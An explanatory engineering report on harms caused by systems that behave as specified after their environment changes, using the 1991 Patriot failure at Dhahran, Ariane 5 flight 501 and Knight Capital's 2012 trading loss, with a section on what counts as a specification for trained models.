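# Harms from systems that behave exactly as specified in a changed environment

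## How a system can meet its specification and still cause harm

Engineers design and test every automated system using assumptions about its surroundings, such as the weather, the traffic, the data or the people it will meet. If the surroundings later change, the system can behave exactly as designed and still hurt someone. No part breaks, and often no alarm sounds, because the system is still following its design. Harms of this kind have occurred with rockets, trading software and driverless taxis, and they now occur with AI agents and chat models. Older methods of safety engineering, which look for parts that fail, tend to miss these harms.

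The *requirement* is the result people want in the world, such as passengers arriving unharmed. The *specification* states how the system must respond to its inputs in order to achieve that result. An *environment assumption* is something that must be true of the surroundings for the specified behaviour to meet the requirement. The *envelope* is the set of conditions in which every environment assumption holds.

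### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98. Alpha Battery, an Army unit with Patriot air defence missiles, was guarding the air base about two miles away. Its radar and computer were on, but it never fired. The battalion's commander watched the Scud approach on a monitor in his bunker and could see that Alpha's radar was not tracking it, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which drew on internal Army documents.

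The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the Army's explanation against the program itself. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the miss to how the computer kept time. When the radar picked up something that might be a Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where a real Scud would be when the radar next looked. The system then processed only what the radar found inside that patch of sky, the "range gate". The clock counted tenths of a second since start-up as a whole number, so the software had to convert the count into seconds.

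To do that it multiplied by 0.1, and one tenth has no exact form in binary, much as one third has none in decimal. The digits run on for ever (0.000110011001100...), and the Patriot's 24-bit registers cut them off. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, a course page by Douglas Arnold, sets out the sum. Each tenth of a second came out short by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of running:

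100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s

The error grows in a straight line with running time, as a selection of GAO's figures makes plain.

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 percent, which happens after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100. (The metres in the table imply a missile somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO quotes for a Scud. At the quoted speed the final shift is nearer 575 metres, still about five times what the system could tolerate.)

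The Patriot was designed for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. The Army expected each battery to move often to avoid detection and to operate for "only a few hours at one location". In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

The Army also had two weeks' notice. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift of the range gate after 8 hours. Officials thought the Israeli pattern of use was atypical, but they confirmed the loss of accuracy, corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify how long. They could have calculated this from the Israeli data,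 since a 20 percent shift in 8 hours implies a 50 percent shift in 20, but GAO found that they never did. They presumed that no crew would leave a battery on long enough for the shift to matter.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to the documents behind The Seattle Times' account, the tape was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, which fits if the last leg to Dhahran took two days. The newspaper's claim that operators received no alert is harder to reconcile with the warning message of 21 February, though operators may not have seen it as an alert because it gave no number of hours and no instruction to restart. Switching the computer off and on, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

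Robert Skeel complicates this case in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). He pointed out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times run slow by the same one part in a million, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. Long running became dangerous because of a change programmers made while adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles. They added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but the program needed it in about half a dozen places and they did not insert it in every one. The computer therefore subtracted a crude time from a precise one, which left the whole 0.34-second error in the result.

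An accurate clock might not have saved the barracks. Army investigators called the software error the most likely explanation but said nobody would ever know for sure. Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave explain the logic behind such cases using a zoo turnstile. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. The controlling software cannot act on that directly because it cannot sense a person entering. It can only detect a coin or a push on the barrier, and lock or unlock the barrier. The programmer therefore needs a rule in those terms, roughly "keep the barrier locked unless there have been more coins than pushes". This rule achieves what the zoo wants only because, with this turnstile,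 nobody gets in without first pushing the barrier and nobody can push it while it is locked.

Call the wish about paying the requirement, R. The rule about coins, pushes and locks is the specification, S. The facts about the turnstile are the environment assumptions, W, for "world". The relation between them is:

W, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that the right-hand side can be proved from the left, so if the assumptions (W) hold and the machine meets its specification, the required result follows. A child who climbs over the barrier makes W false. The software still counts coins and pushes correctly, but the child has entered the zoo without paying.

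Jackson and Zave let S mention only events that the machine shares with its surroundings and constrain only those the machine controls, and S may not depend on the future. R has no such limits, and usually concerns things that the machine cannot sense. Every specification for such a requirement therefore relies on facts about the world to connect the two. Jackson and Zave also separate statements of fact from statements of desire. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which condenses a later paper of theirs, puts W in the indicative mood (how things are, whatever the machine does) and both R and S in the optative (how someone would like them to be). Jackson and Zave did not know how the turnstile would respond to an odd sequence of lock and unlock signals, so they left that behaviour undescribed instead of guessing.

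The Patriot case fits the same form. R is that the battery intercepts Scuds heading for the air base. S is the behaviour of the program the Army had accepted and fielded, which takes the radar returns and the clock count, computes the range gate by the programmed steps, and engages a Scud that stays inside it. W includes the assumption that someone restarts the computer every few hours, which keeps the count small. On 25 February the computer carried out S, but the crew had not restarted it for four days, so W was false and R failed. Before the war's last week the assumption had mostly held, because crews usually shut the computers off briefly after several hours. They did this out of habit and were not required to, and according to The Seattle Times nobody then understood that running the computers for long periods without a break could do harm.

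Whether the Patriot software met its specification depends on the system requirements, which GAO does not quote. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, notes that GAO gives the impression that intended running times were short but never states whether the requirements contained a time limit. If they called for accurate tracking for some hours after start-up, the software complied. If they called for accurate tracking without qualification, the software broke its specification around the twentieth hour, and the failure at Dhahran was due to a programming fault that short deployments had kept hidden. The half-finished repair that Skeel describes supports the second reading. The case illustrates well how W can fail unnoticed, but it is a poor example of faultless code.

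*Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of military software accidents, attributes the failure to examine W to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractor that wrote its software. Operators of military systems usually get a say only in the last stages of procurement, when changing the design is slow and expensive. The contractor controls S, but the soldiers in the field with the battery are best placed to know whether W is true. This explanation fits the facts at Dhahran fairly well, although the Project Office had the Israeli users' data and discounted it.

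Engineers who build driverless vehicles document the conditions (places, weather, speeds, times) in which an automated system is designed to work. They call these conditions the *operational design domain*. The equivalent for the Patriot missile system would have included the instruction "restart at least every eight hours."

### Reliability, safety and hazards without a fault

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, has argued for decades that her field confuses reliability with safety. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. (A component's requirements, in her terms, are its specification here.) Neither property implies the other. For example, a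 chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood.

Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, a normal kind of noise that the engineers expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the onboard software shut down the descent engines while the craft was still above the surface. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. The legs and the software both worked, so adding a spare leg or a second copy of the software would not have prevented it.

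Her definition covers reliability only "under given conditions." If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, she observes, nobody says the brakes failed. They worked as designed, but stopping in time would have required more. A reliability figure therefore depends on assumptions about the environment, and a reader who sees only the figure cannot tell what they are. Operators who ignore a procedure are unreliable in her sense, but they sometimes prevent an accident by doing so, as a soldier at Dhahran would have if he had switched the computer off and on without orders.

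Carmakers have turned a similar idea into a standard. Their older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These can lie in the specification, as when nobody wrote down what the car should do at a flooded road, or in performance, as when a camera sees poorly against a low sun. The predecessor document, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), describes the problem more plainly as potentially hazardous behaviour by a system that is free from faults. Among its examples are functions that misread a situation, including those built with machine learning, and functions that cope badly with varied environmental conditions. According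 to the document, such hazards usually appear only when something in the surroundings triggers them.

The standard sorts the situations a vehicle may meet into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers have identified the situation and the system copes | Engineers have identified the situation and the system does not cope |
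| Unknown | Nobody has considered it, and the system would cope | Nobody has considered it, and the system would not cope |

Engineers try to reduce the number of unsafe situations, both known and unknown. According to the software company itemis's glossary, they deal with known ones by improving the function, sharpening the specification or restricting where and when people may use the system. They can only search for unknown ones, through scenario analysis, simulation and trials in real conditions. Some unknown risk always remains, and the manufacturer has to make a defensible case that it is small. The ISO standard has separate chapters for known and unknown scenarios because a test plan can list the known ones but only sample for the others.

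The scheme was written for cars, but it fits Dhahran surprisingly well. For the Project Office, running the system for 20 hours was an unknown unsafe situation until 11 February, when the Israeli data made it a known one. The office could then have restricted use immediately, while a software fix would take longer, but it chose only the fix.

### What counts as specified for a trained model

An investigator could at least open the Patriot's program and read the steps. A trained model, such as the network that detects pedestrians for a car or the one behind a chatbot, has no equivalent program to read. Its developers adjust a very large number of numerical parameters until the outputs score well on examples, and nobody writes down what the model must do for each possible input. Instead of a complete specification, people have three things that can conflict with one another: a written policy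 on how the model should behave, a training objective (the score that the training procedure drives up), and a record of how the model behaved in tests before release.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort incoming letters by urgency. The policy is to flag every letter that reports a new symptom. The model was trained to match labels that clerks gave to old letters, and the clerks tended to overlook symptoms mentioned in the final paragraph. The model did well in tests, but these used typed letters from one clinic, few of which had anything important at the end. Then a typed letter arrives with a new symptom in its last line. Under the policy, the letter should be flagged, but the training objective favours not flagging it. The tests give little guidance either way.

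A handwritten letter from a second clinic is an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the data on which the model was trained. The policy applies to the letter in principle, but no test resembled it. The objective shaped the model's parameters during training but plays no part in use, so two models with identical scores on it may treat the letter in opposite ways.

For this reason, it makes sense to define a trained model's specification as the written policy plus the behaviour confirmed by testing, and to exclude the training objective. Users and operators rely on the policy and the test results, and few of them ever see the objective. A model then behaves as specified when it follows the policy in the way that testing led people to expect. If the model had missed symptoms in final paragraphs during testing, the hospital would have had evidence that it was defective, and no change in the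 environment would be needed to explain the harm.

Under this definition, nobody can derive R from a policy and a table of test scores in the way Jackson and Zave derive it for the turnstile, because a policy in ordinary language leaves many cases open and tests sample only a few of the endless possible inputs. A finding that a model behaved as specified therefore shows only that its behaviour matched what people had good grounds to expect. The finding also depends on an environment assumption common to all trained models, that the inputs they meet in use resemble the ones in their tests.

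### Harms that look similar

Harms from a changed environment meet two conditions that together distinguish them from related harms. The system did what its specification called for, and that behaviour would have met the requirement in the conditions the designers assumed.

For a coding error, the answer to the first question is no. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter burned up because one module gave figures in pound-seconds while the rest of the spacecraft expected newton-seconds. Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails* points out that the module went against documented advice and was wrong from the start, in the environment it was built for. The essay also treats every bug as part of the design, which is close to the objection that all harms of the kind discussed in this report are really specification errors.

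A system can meet its specification and still cause harm because its objective was badly chosen from the start. Suppose a call centre's managers set its software to minimise the average length of calls, and the software learns to hang up on people with difficult problems. The software does exactly what the managers asked, and it would have been harmful whenever they used it and whoever called.

Systems that have learned a goal other than the intended one are hard to distinguish from systems that cause harm while meeting their specification, because both problems come to light when conditions change. Suppose developers want a warehouse robot to carry boxes to the packing station, but train it only in buildings where the station is by the north door. The robot may have learned to carry boxes to the north door instead, and tests won't reveal this until someone moves the station. If it then keeps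 taking boxes to the door, it is violating its specification, so the case falls outside this category. The case would belong if the robot took the boxes to the station as instructed and blocked a fire exit that builders had opened there the week before. An observer who sees only the accident may not be able to tell which happened, and for trained models the distinction will often stay unclear.

Attacks differ from drift in a system's environment because someone creates the harmful conditions on purpose, and will do so again after each repair. In 2014, security researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library. Ordinary requests did no damage, but a specially crafted request could read data from a server's memory, and about 17 percent of secure web servers were exposed. ISO also treats attacks separately, leaving cybersecurity threats outside its standard on intended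 functionality.

The Mars Polar Lander is a borderline case. Its software met its specification and would have landed the craft safely if signals from the legs had always meant touchdown. But that assumption was already false before launch, so the failure did not require a change in the environment.

### Where people can prevent the harm

The relation W, S ⊢ R suggests three ways to intervene. People can change the specification S so that it relies on fewer assumptions, check whether the assumptions W about the environment still hold, or act on the environment to keep them true.

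At Dhahran, changing the specification would have meant requiring accurate conversion of clock time everywhere in the program, or removing the need for it. Ladkin reports that another engineer, Martyn Thomas, asked why the range gate depended on time since start-up when time since the current radar scan began would have been enough. With that choice, even the crude conversion would have been harmless, and W would no longer have needed the assumption about restarts. Changes of this sort are the most durable, but they are slow to put in place. The corrected program took ten days after release to reach Dhahran, and crews had to shut a battery down for an hour or two to install each new version.

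*Environment monitoring* means that the system or people check during use whether the assumptions still hold. It would have been easy here because the computer already counted its running time in tenths of a second. A single comparison could have triggered a warning lamp when the count reached 720,000, or twenty hours. The battery had neither this check nor a built-in data recorder. Portable recorders existed, but US commanders declined to use them because they believed the devices might cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use them, which is how the Project Office learned of the problem. Most assumptions are harder to check than running time. Detecting whether a camera image is unlike anything in a model's training data, for example, requires statistical methods, which have their own error rates.

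A monitor is useful only if the system or its operator acts on its report. The *fallback* is what the system does once it, or its operator, judges that it is outside its envelope. For the Patriot this was a restart, which left it blind for a minute or so. A *false alarm*, a report that the system is outside its envelope when it is inside, would have left the crew blind for that minute unnecessarily. Leveson describes the general conflict: retreating to a safe state protects people but gives up the mission, while carrying on serves the mission at a higher risk. How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on how much harm the fallback can do, and in air defence a blind minute at the wrong moment could be fatal too.

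*Operational controls* are limits imposed by whoever runs the system, such as area restrictions, network isolation, spending caps, staffing, and shutdown procedures. They need no new software or detector. An order to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift of the range gate at or below 20 percent, which the system could tolerate. Restarting would have taken at most 90 seconds in each eight hours, about 0.3 percent of the battery's time. On 11 February, fourteen days before the Scud arrived, the Project Office had the data to justify that order.

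## Ariane 5 flight 501: software carried over to a faster rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course over Kourou in French Guiana and exploded about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. It had no crew, and nobody was hurt. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs (370 million US dollars) and a year's delay to the programme. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Lions explained in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that an unnecessary calculation caused the rocket to lose its guidance.

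It is doubtful whether the Patriot's software met its specification. The Ariane case is clearer, at least for the last step. The unit that failed detected an error and switched itself off, as its specification required.

### From ignition to break-up

A rocket like Ariane 5 steers by swivelling its engine nozzles. The main computer calculates the nozzle angles from data on the rocket's attitude (which way it points) and its movement. These data come from an inertial reference system, a box with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own processor. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup. Their design, and especially their software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

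Before launch, each unit works out which way is down and which way is north. This process, called alignment, requires the rocket to stand still. Once the rocket moves, the software treats the motion as sensor error and the results are meaningless, but on Ariane 5 the software kept calculating them for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

The reason dates from earlier Ariane models. On Ariane 4, the units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition. If controllers halted the countdown in the next few seconds, a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they might miss a short launch window. Engineers therefore kept alignment running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that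 the two rockets would share software. The Board presumed that nobody wanted to change software that worked well.

| Seconds from ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The inertial units enter flight mode, with 50 seconds of alignment to run |
| about 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit shuts down |
| about 36.75 | The active unit shuts down |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 | Alignment would have ended |

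While aligning, the software computes a number called the horizontal bias, or BH, which indicates how precise the alignment is. BH depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses, and Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. At 36.7 seconds, BH became too large for the space the software allotted to it, and the processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an instruction. The specification required the unit to respond to every exception by reporting the failure to the main computer, saving the details in permanent memory and stopping the processor.

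The backup stopped first, so when the active unit stopped a twentieth of a second later, the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was transmitting a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and the resulting forces tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system. Investigators recovered both units near the launch pad and read the details saved in their memory. Simulations using the rocket's actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

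### Why 16 bits were enough on Ariane 4

The software converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number, a format for very large and very small values, to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only represent whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

The Board published no values of BH, but two of its findings allow an estimate. Ariane 5 reached the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off, and its horizontal velocity grew five times as fast as Ariane 4's. The estimate assumes that BH is proportional to horizontal velocity and that this velocity grows at a steady rate.

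| Seconds after lift-off | BH on Ariane 4 (estimate) | BH on Ariane 5 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,184 | 10,922 |
| 20 | 4,369 | 21,845 |
| 30 | 6,553 | 32,767 |
| 40 | 8,738 | 43,689 |

On these figures, Ariane 4 used about a quarter of the available range before alignment ended. A real rocket gains horizontal velocity faster as it tilts over, so assuming a steady rate gives only a rough estimate. If BH grew with the square of time instead, Ariane 4 would have reached about 11,650, little more than a third of the limit. Either way, one extra bit would have been enough for Ariane 5, since a 17-bit signed integer can hold values up to 65,535.

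Engineers also chose the largest physical value that the converted number could represent. Garlington (1997), who worked on flight-control software for fighter aircraft, explains in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that software usually divides such a number by a step size before converting it. In Garlington's example, which uses invented values, engineers decide that a quantity will never exceed 25 and spread that range over 16 bits. A maximum of 20 on Ariane 4 then becomes 26,214, which fits, but a value five times as large would become about 131,000, too large for 16 bits. A coarser step would make the larger value fit with some loss of precision, but the engineers would have to know that they needed the wider range.

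The software could also have checked the number before converting it. *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management* (palm123, 2020), published on the French site LinuxFr, reproduces what appears to be the original code. For the vertical bias, the program checks whether the value is within the limits and, if it isn't, stores the nearest number that fits. It converts the horizontal bias (BH) without this check. The same few lines would have stored 32,767 for BH, which would have been wrong, but nobody was using the calculation.

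Engineers deliberately left the check out to save processing time, because they wanted to use no more than 80 percent of the processor's capacity. They had examined every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk in such conversions. They protected four and left three, including BH, unprotected because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of BH on Ariane 4. Lions found no justification for the belief in the source code and no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to test it. In *Logiciels*, the record of a seminar by the computer scientist Gérard Berry, Berry and Lefebvre (1996) point out that the project left a piece of code unprotected to save processor time, when removing the code would have saved more.

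### Two units with the same false assumption

Engineers carry a spare because two units rarely break at once. Suppose that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance (*p*) of a hardware breakdown during a flight. If breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both is *p*², or one in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance (*c*) that the flight will violate an assumption built into the software of both. The chance of losing both is then roughly

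*c* + *p*² = 0.01 + 0.000001 = 0.010001

A third identical unit would lower this only to 0.010000001, because extra copies reduce the second term but not *c*. On the new trajectory *c* was close to 1, and according to Berry and Lefebvre, a hundred rockets would all have exploded at the same point.

Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, concluded that the copies must differ from each other to be safe, unless somebody has proved the design correct. Berry doubted that this was practical, because writing the software twice doubles the cost and the system has to choose between the two versions when they disagree. He had seen systems that always took the answer on the left. A second version might not have saved flight 501 either. Two teams working from a specification that left out the new trajectory could both have decided that 16 bits were enough.

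The order to stop the processor came from the same way of thinking. According to the Board, the Ariane programme had a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. If a part has broken, it makes sense to shut down the unit so that a healthy one can take over. Robert Eachus, posting in a newsgroup from the research organisation MITRE, said engineers had proved that an overflow at this point on Ariane 4 could only mean faulty hardware. If he is right, leaving out the check and shutting down were both sound decisions for the old rocket, and the new trajectory invalidated them.

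The exception worked rather well as environment monitoring, although nobody had intended it to. Within a fraction of a second, it showed that an assumption about the rocket's motion no longer held. The rocket broke up about two seconds later, too soon for anyone to intervene, so the outcome depended on the fallback, which engineers had chosen years earlier to handle hardware failures. A suitable fallback would have been to abandon alignment and keep measuring. The gyroscopes and accelerometers were working, and the Board thought the processors could have continued to supply their best estimates of attitude.

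Several of its recommendations follow from this. Alignment should stop at lift-off, and no software should run in flight unless the rocket needs it. Where possible, an exception should affect only the task in which it occurs. The third recommendation is the most general: "Do not allow any sensor [...] to stop sending best effort data."

Under that rule alone, a unit with a broken gyroscope may send data that are worse than none, and if it never reports a failure, the main computer will not switch to the healthy backup. Garlington notes that the Board did not say how a unit should calculate its best estimates. A unit probably has to send data and also warn that they may be wrong, and the main computer has to be able to tell a warning from a measurement. Le Lann criticised Ariane 5 for not separating the two. He accepted, however, that recognising the diagnostic message would not have saved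 this flight, because there would have been no attitude data left to steer by.

### What the specification and the tests left out

The companies and agencies involved had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements and specification for the inertial units. Lions gives this as the main reason the supplier never tested a unit with the new rocket's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory, although it had rigorously tested the units against physical conditions beyond those it expected on Ariane 5. The supplier could have run the missing test on the ground by mounting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure.

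Tests of the complete control system offered another chance. Engineers ran many *closed-loop* simulations, in which the computer's commands change the simulated rocket's motion and the new motion feeds back into the computer. Software models took the place of the two inertial units. The original plan was to include the real ones, but the project dropped it in 1992, for four reasons:

- The units should already have passed all the necessary tests on their own.
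- The test electronics could not produce signals as precise as the navigation software needed.
- Engineers could simulate breakdowns with a model but not with real equipment.
- The units worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulator in steps of six.

The Board considered these arguments technically valid but thought they overlooked that a system test should also show whether the whole system works for its particular job. It would have accepted less precise signals in order to include the real units in the test. The argument that the units had already passed their own tests looks weakest in hindsight, because those tests had not covered an Ariane 5 flight either.

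The Board recommended putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, and running complete closed-loop simulations with as much real equipment as possible before any mission. It also recommended reviewing all flight software to identify every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA undertook to follow all the recommendations. It would turn alignment off after lift-off, stop faults from shutting down the processor, and simulate real trajectories on the units' electronics. The next two Ariane 5 flights had alignment off after lift-off, according to Le Lann's later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*.

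### The dispute over the cause

Hardly anyone disputes this sequence of events, but engineers and computer scientists argued for years about what to call the cause. The Board blamed "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system".

Le Lann thought this blamed the wrong people. The range of BH depends on how fast the rocket flies, and a programmer cannot be expected to know that physics. If engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16-bit limit, he argued, the rocket would have exploded in the same way, and the Board would have called it a hardware error. He blamed *systems engineering*, the work of dividing a project into parts and telling the builders of each part what it must do and under what conditions. Nobody had listed the quantities that the computers shared with the outside world, given their ranges or stated when alignment should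 run. In the later note, he added that only an Ariane 5 engineer could have known that the new rocket did not need alignment after lift-off. Peter Ladkin calls Le Lann's argument compelling in *The Ariane 5 Failure*.

Under Le Lann's approach, the project would have written a complete description of Ariane 5 and its surroundings, then proved that the design satisfied it before anyone wrote code. This would have dealt with both the size of BH and the unnecessary alignment. Le Lann was recommending a kind of method that his own research group was developing. The proof would also still have depended on someone entering the right trajectory. But he was right that the programmers could not have deduced Ariane 5's velocity from their own specification, however carefully they worked.

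In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) blamed the failure on reusing a component without a precise statement of what it needed. They wanted every reusable piece of software to carry a *precondition*, a condition that must be true whenever another program calls it. For the conversion, they proposed writing `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias` in the code. This check could trigger an alarm during testing or in flight, although they doubted it would stay switched on in a rocket with limited processing power. They expected more from reviewers, who would have checked the preconditions and seen that Ariane 5 broke this one. They concluded that "Reuse without a contract is sheer folly!" They held up Eiffel, a language from Meyer's company, as a model.

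Garlington examined each step needed for the precondition to prevent the failure. The original team might never have written it, because they thought an overflow so improbable. Reviewers would have needed to know the whole rocket and compare the limit with a trajectory that the specification deliberately omitted. The check would not have failed in testing, because no test used that trajectory. In flight, a check that raised an exception would have shut the unit down anyway. He also found two mistakes in the proposed precondition. It accepts an integer, but the failure occurred during conversion to an integer, before the check could run. It also sets no lower limit. Garlington thought an integrated test with the real units would very probably have caught the problem, even with unchanged code and no review.

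Meyer replied that once a bug is known, people can think of many methods that could have found it, and that the article was a warning about reuse. *Papers on the Ariane-5 crash and Design by Contract* (Irvine, 1997) quotes a message in which Jézéquel also accepted that integration testing was part of the problem, though a smaller part.

The Board's findings support Jézéquel and Meyer more than Garlington's critique suggests, although he is right that a precondition alone would probably not have saved the rocket. Lions noted that the specification of the inertial units listed no restrictions on their use. The Board wanted a declaration of such restrictions to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and thought it would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. To see that conflict, somebody had to compare the largest BH that the unit could handle with the largest that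 Ariane 5 would produce. Jézéquel and Meyer's remedy would have recorded the unit's limit, Le Lann's would have supplied the value for the new rocket, and the Board asked for both.

In *Ariane 5*, Nuseibeh (1997) noticed that the diagnoses he had heard tended to follow professional lines, with test engineers blaming the tests and designers blaming the design. He considered all of them valid and added another, poor risk management. He argued that leaving BH unprotected was the correct decision when the engineers made it, but became wrong when the requirements changed and nobody revisited it. He recommended reviewing old risk decisions whenever a project changes. On Ariane 5, that would have meant reconsidering the decision about the three unprotected variables as soon as the new trajectory was known.

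## Knight Capital: old trading code that ran again

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital ran an old trading function that it had meant to delete, unlike the unnecessary calculation in Ariane 5, which engineers had chosen to keep. The function bought and sold shares for 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case after an investigation, describes what happened in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

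### How the old function lost its stopping rule

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. For some parent orders, a function in the router called Power Peg sent the child orders. A counter added up the shares traded, and Power Peg stopped when the count reached the size of the parent order. The SEC did not describe the trading strategy that Power Peg was used for.

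Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005, programmers moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it, but they did not retest Power Peg. If activated after that change, Power Peg would send child orders without tracking whether exchanges had filled them. Another part of Knight's system recorded when a parent order was complete but did not send that information to SMARS.

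In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange announced a programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August, and Knight wrote code to take part. To identify the orders that qualified, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if every server had the new code and none still had the Power Peg code.

Technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. One technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. A "yes" flag would now start the new programme on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

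### The morning of 1 August

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., after some customers had sent qualifying orders for early trading. An internal system began sending staff automated emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30.

The emails went to a group of employees, who generally did not read messages of this type. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and had no procedure for monitoring them. Staff did not use them to diagnose the problem after the market opened either. The message gave a specific clue, because it named a function that nobody should have been using. The SEC concluded that a procedure for handling these emails could have prevented the loss.

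When the market opened, seven servers handled the new programme's orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC describes the customer orders as small retail orders, but the trades covered 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million per order.

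Senior staff saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large positions came from. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, gave no automatic warnings and did not display each account's limits. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

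Knight left SMARS connected to the market while its technology staff looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which is often a sensible first step after a recent change. This made things worse, because flagged orders sent to those servers now activated Power Peg too. According to the SEC, the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

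By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its trading also moved prices for other investors, and in 37 stocks the price shifted by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the volume. Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Its rival Getco helped rescue it, and the two firms later merged.

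### Did the system behave as specified?

This was arguably a harm from a changed environment, if we consider Power Peg alone and take its specification to be "send child orders until the counter shows that the parent order is complete". That behaviour was safe as long as Power Peg received the counter's updates and only orders meant for it carried the flag. Knight broke the first condition in 2005 and the second in 2012. The code on the eighth server then ran as specified in a changed environment.

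The case against counting Knight as an example starts with the router as a whole. SMARS was supposed to fill each customer's order once, and it did not. Announcing the settlement, the SEC (2013) blamed "two critical technology missteps", the moved counter and the incomplete installation, both in Knight's own software. The seven correctly updated servers properly handled the same kind of orders that morning, which is good evidence that SMARS could handle the market conditions.

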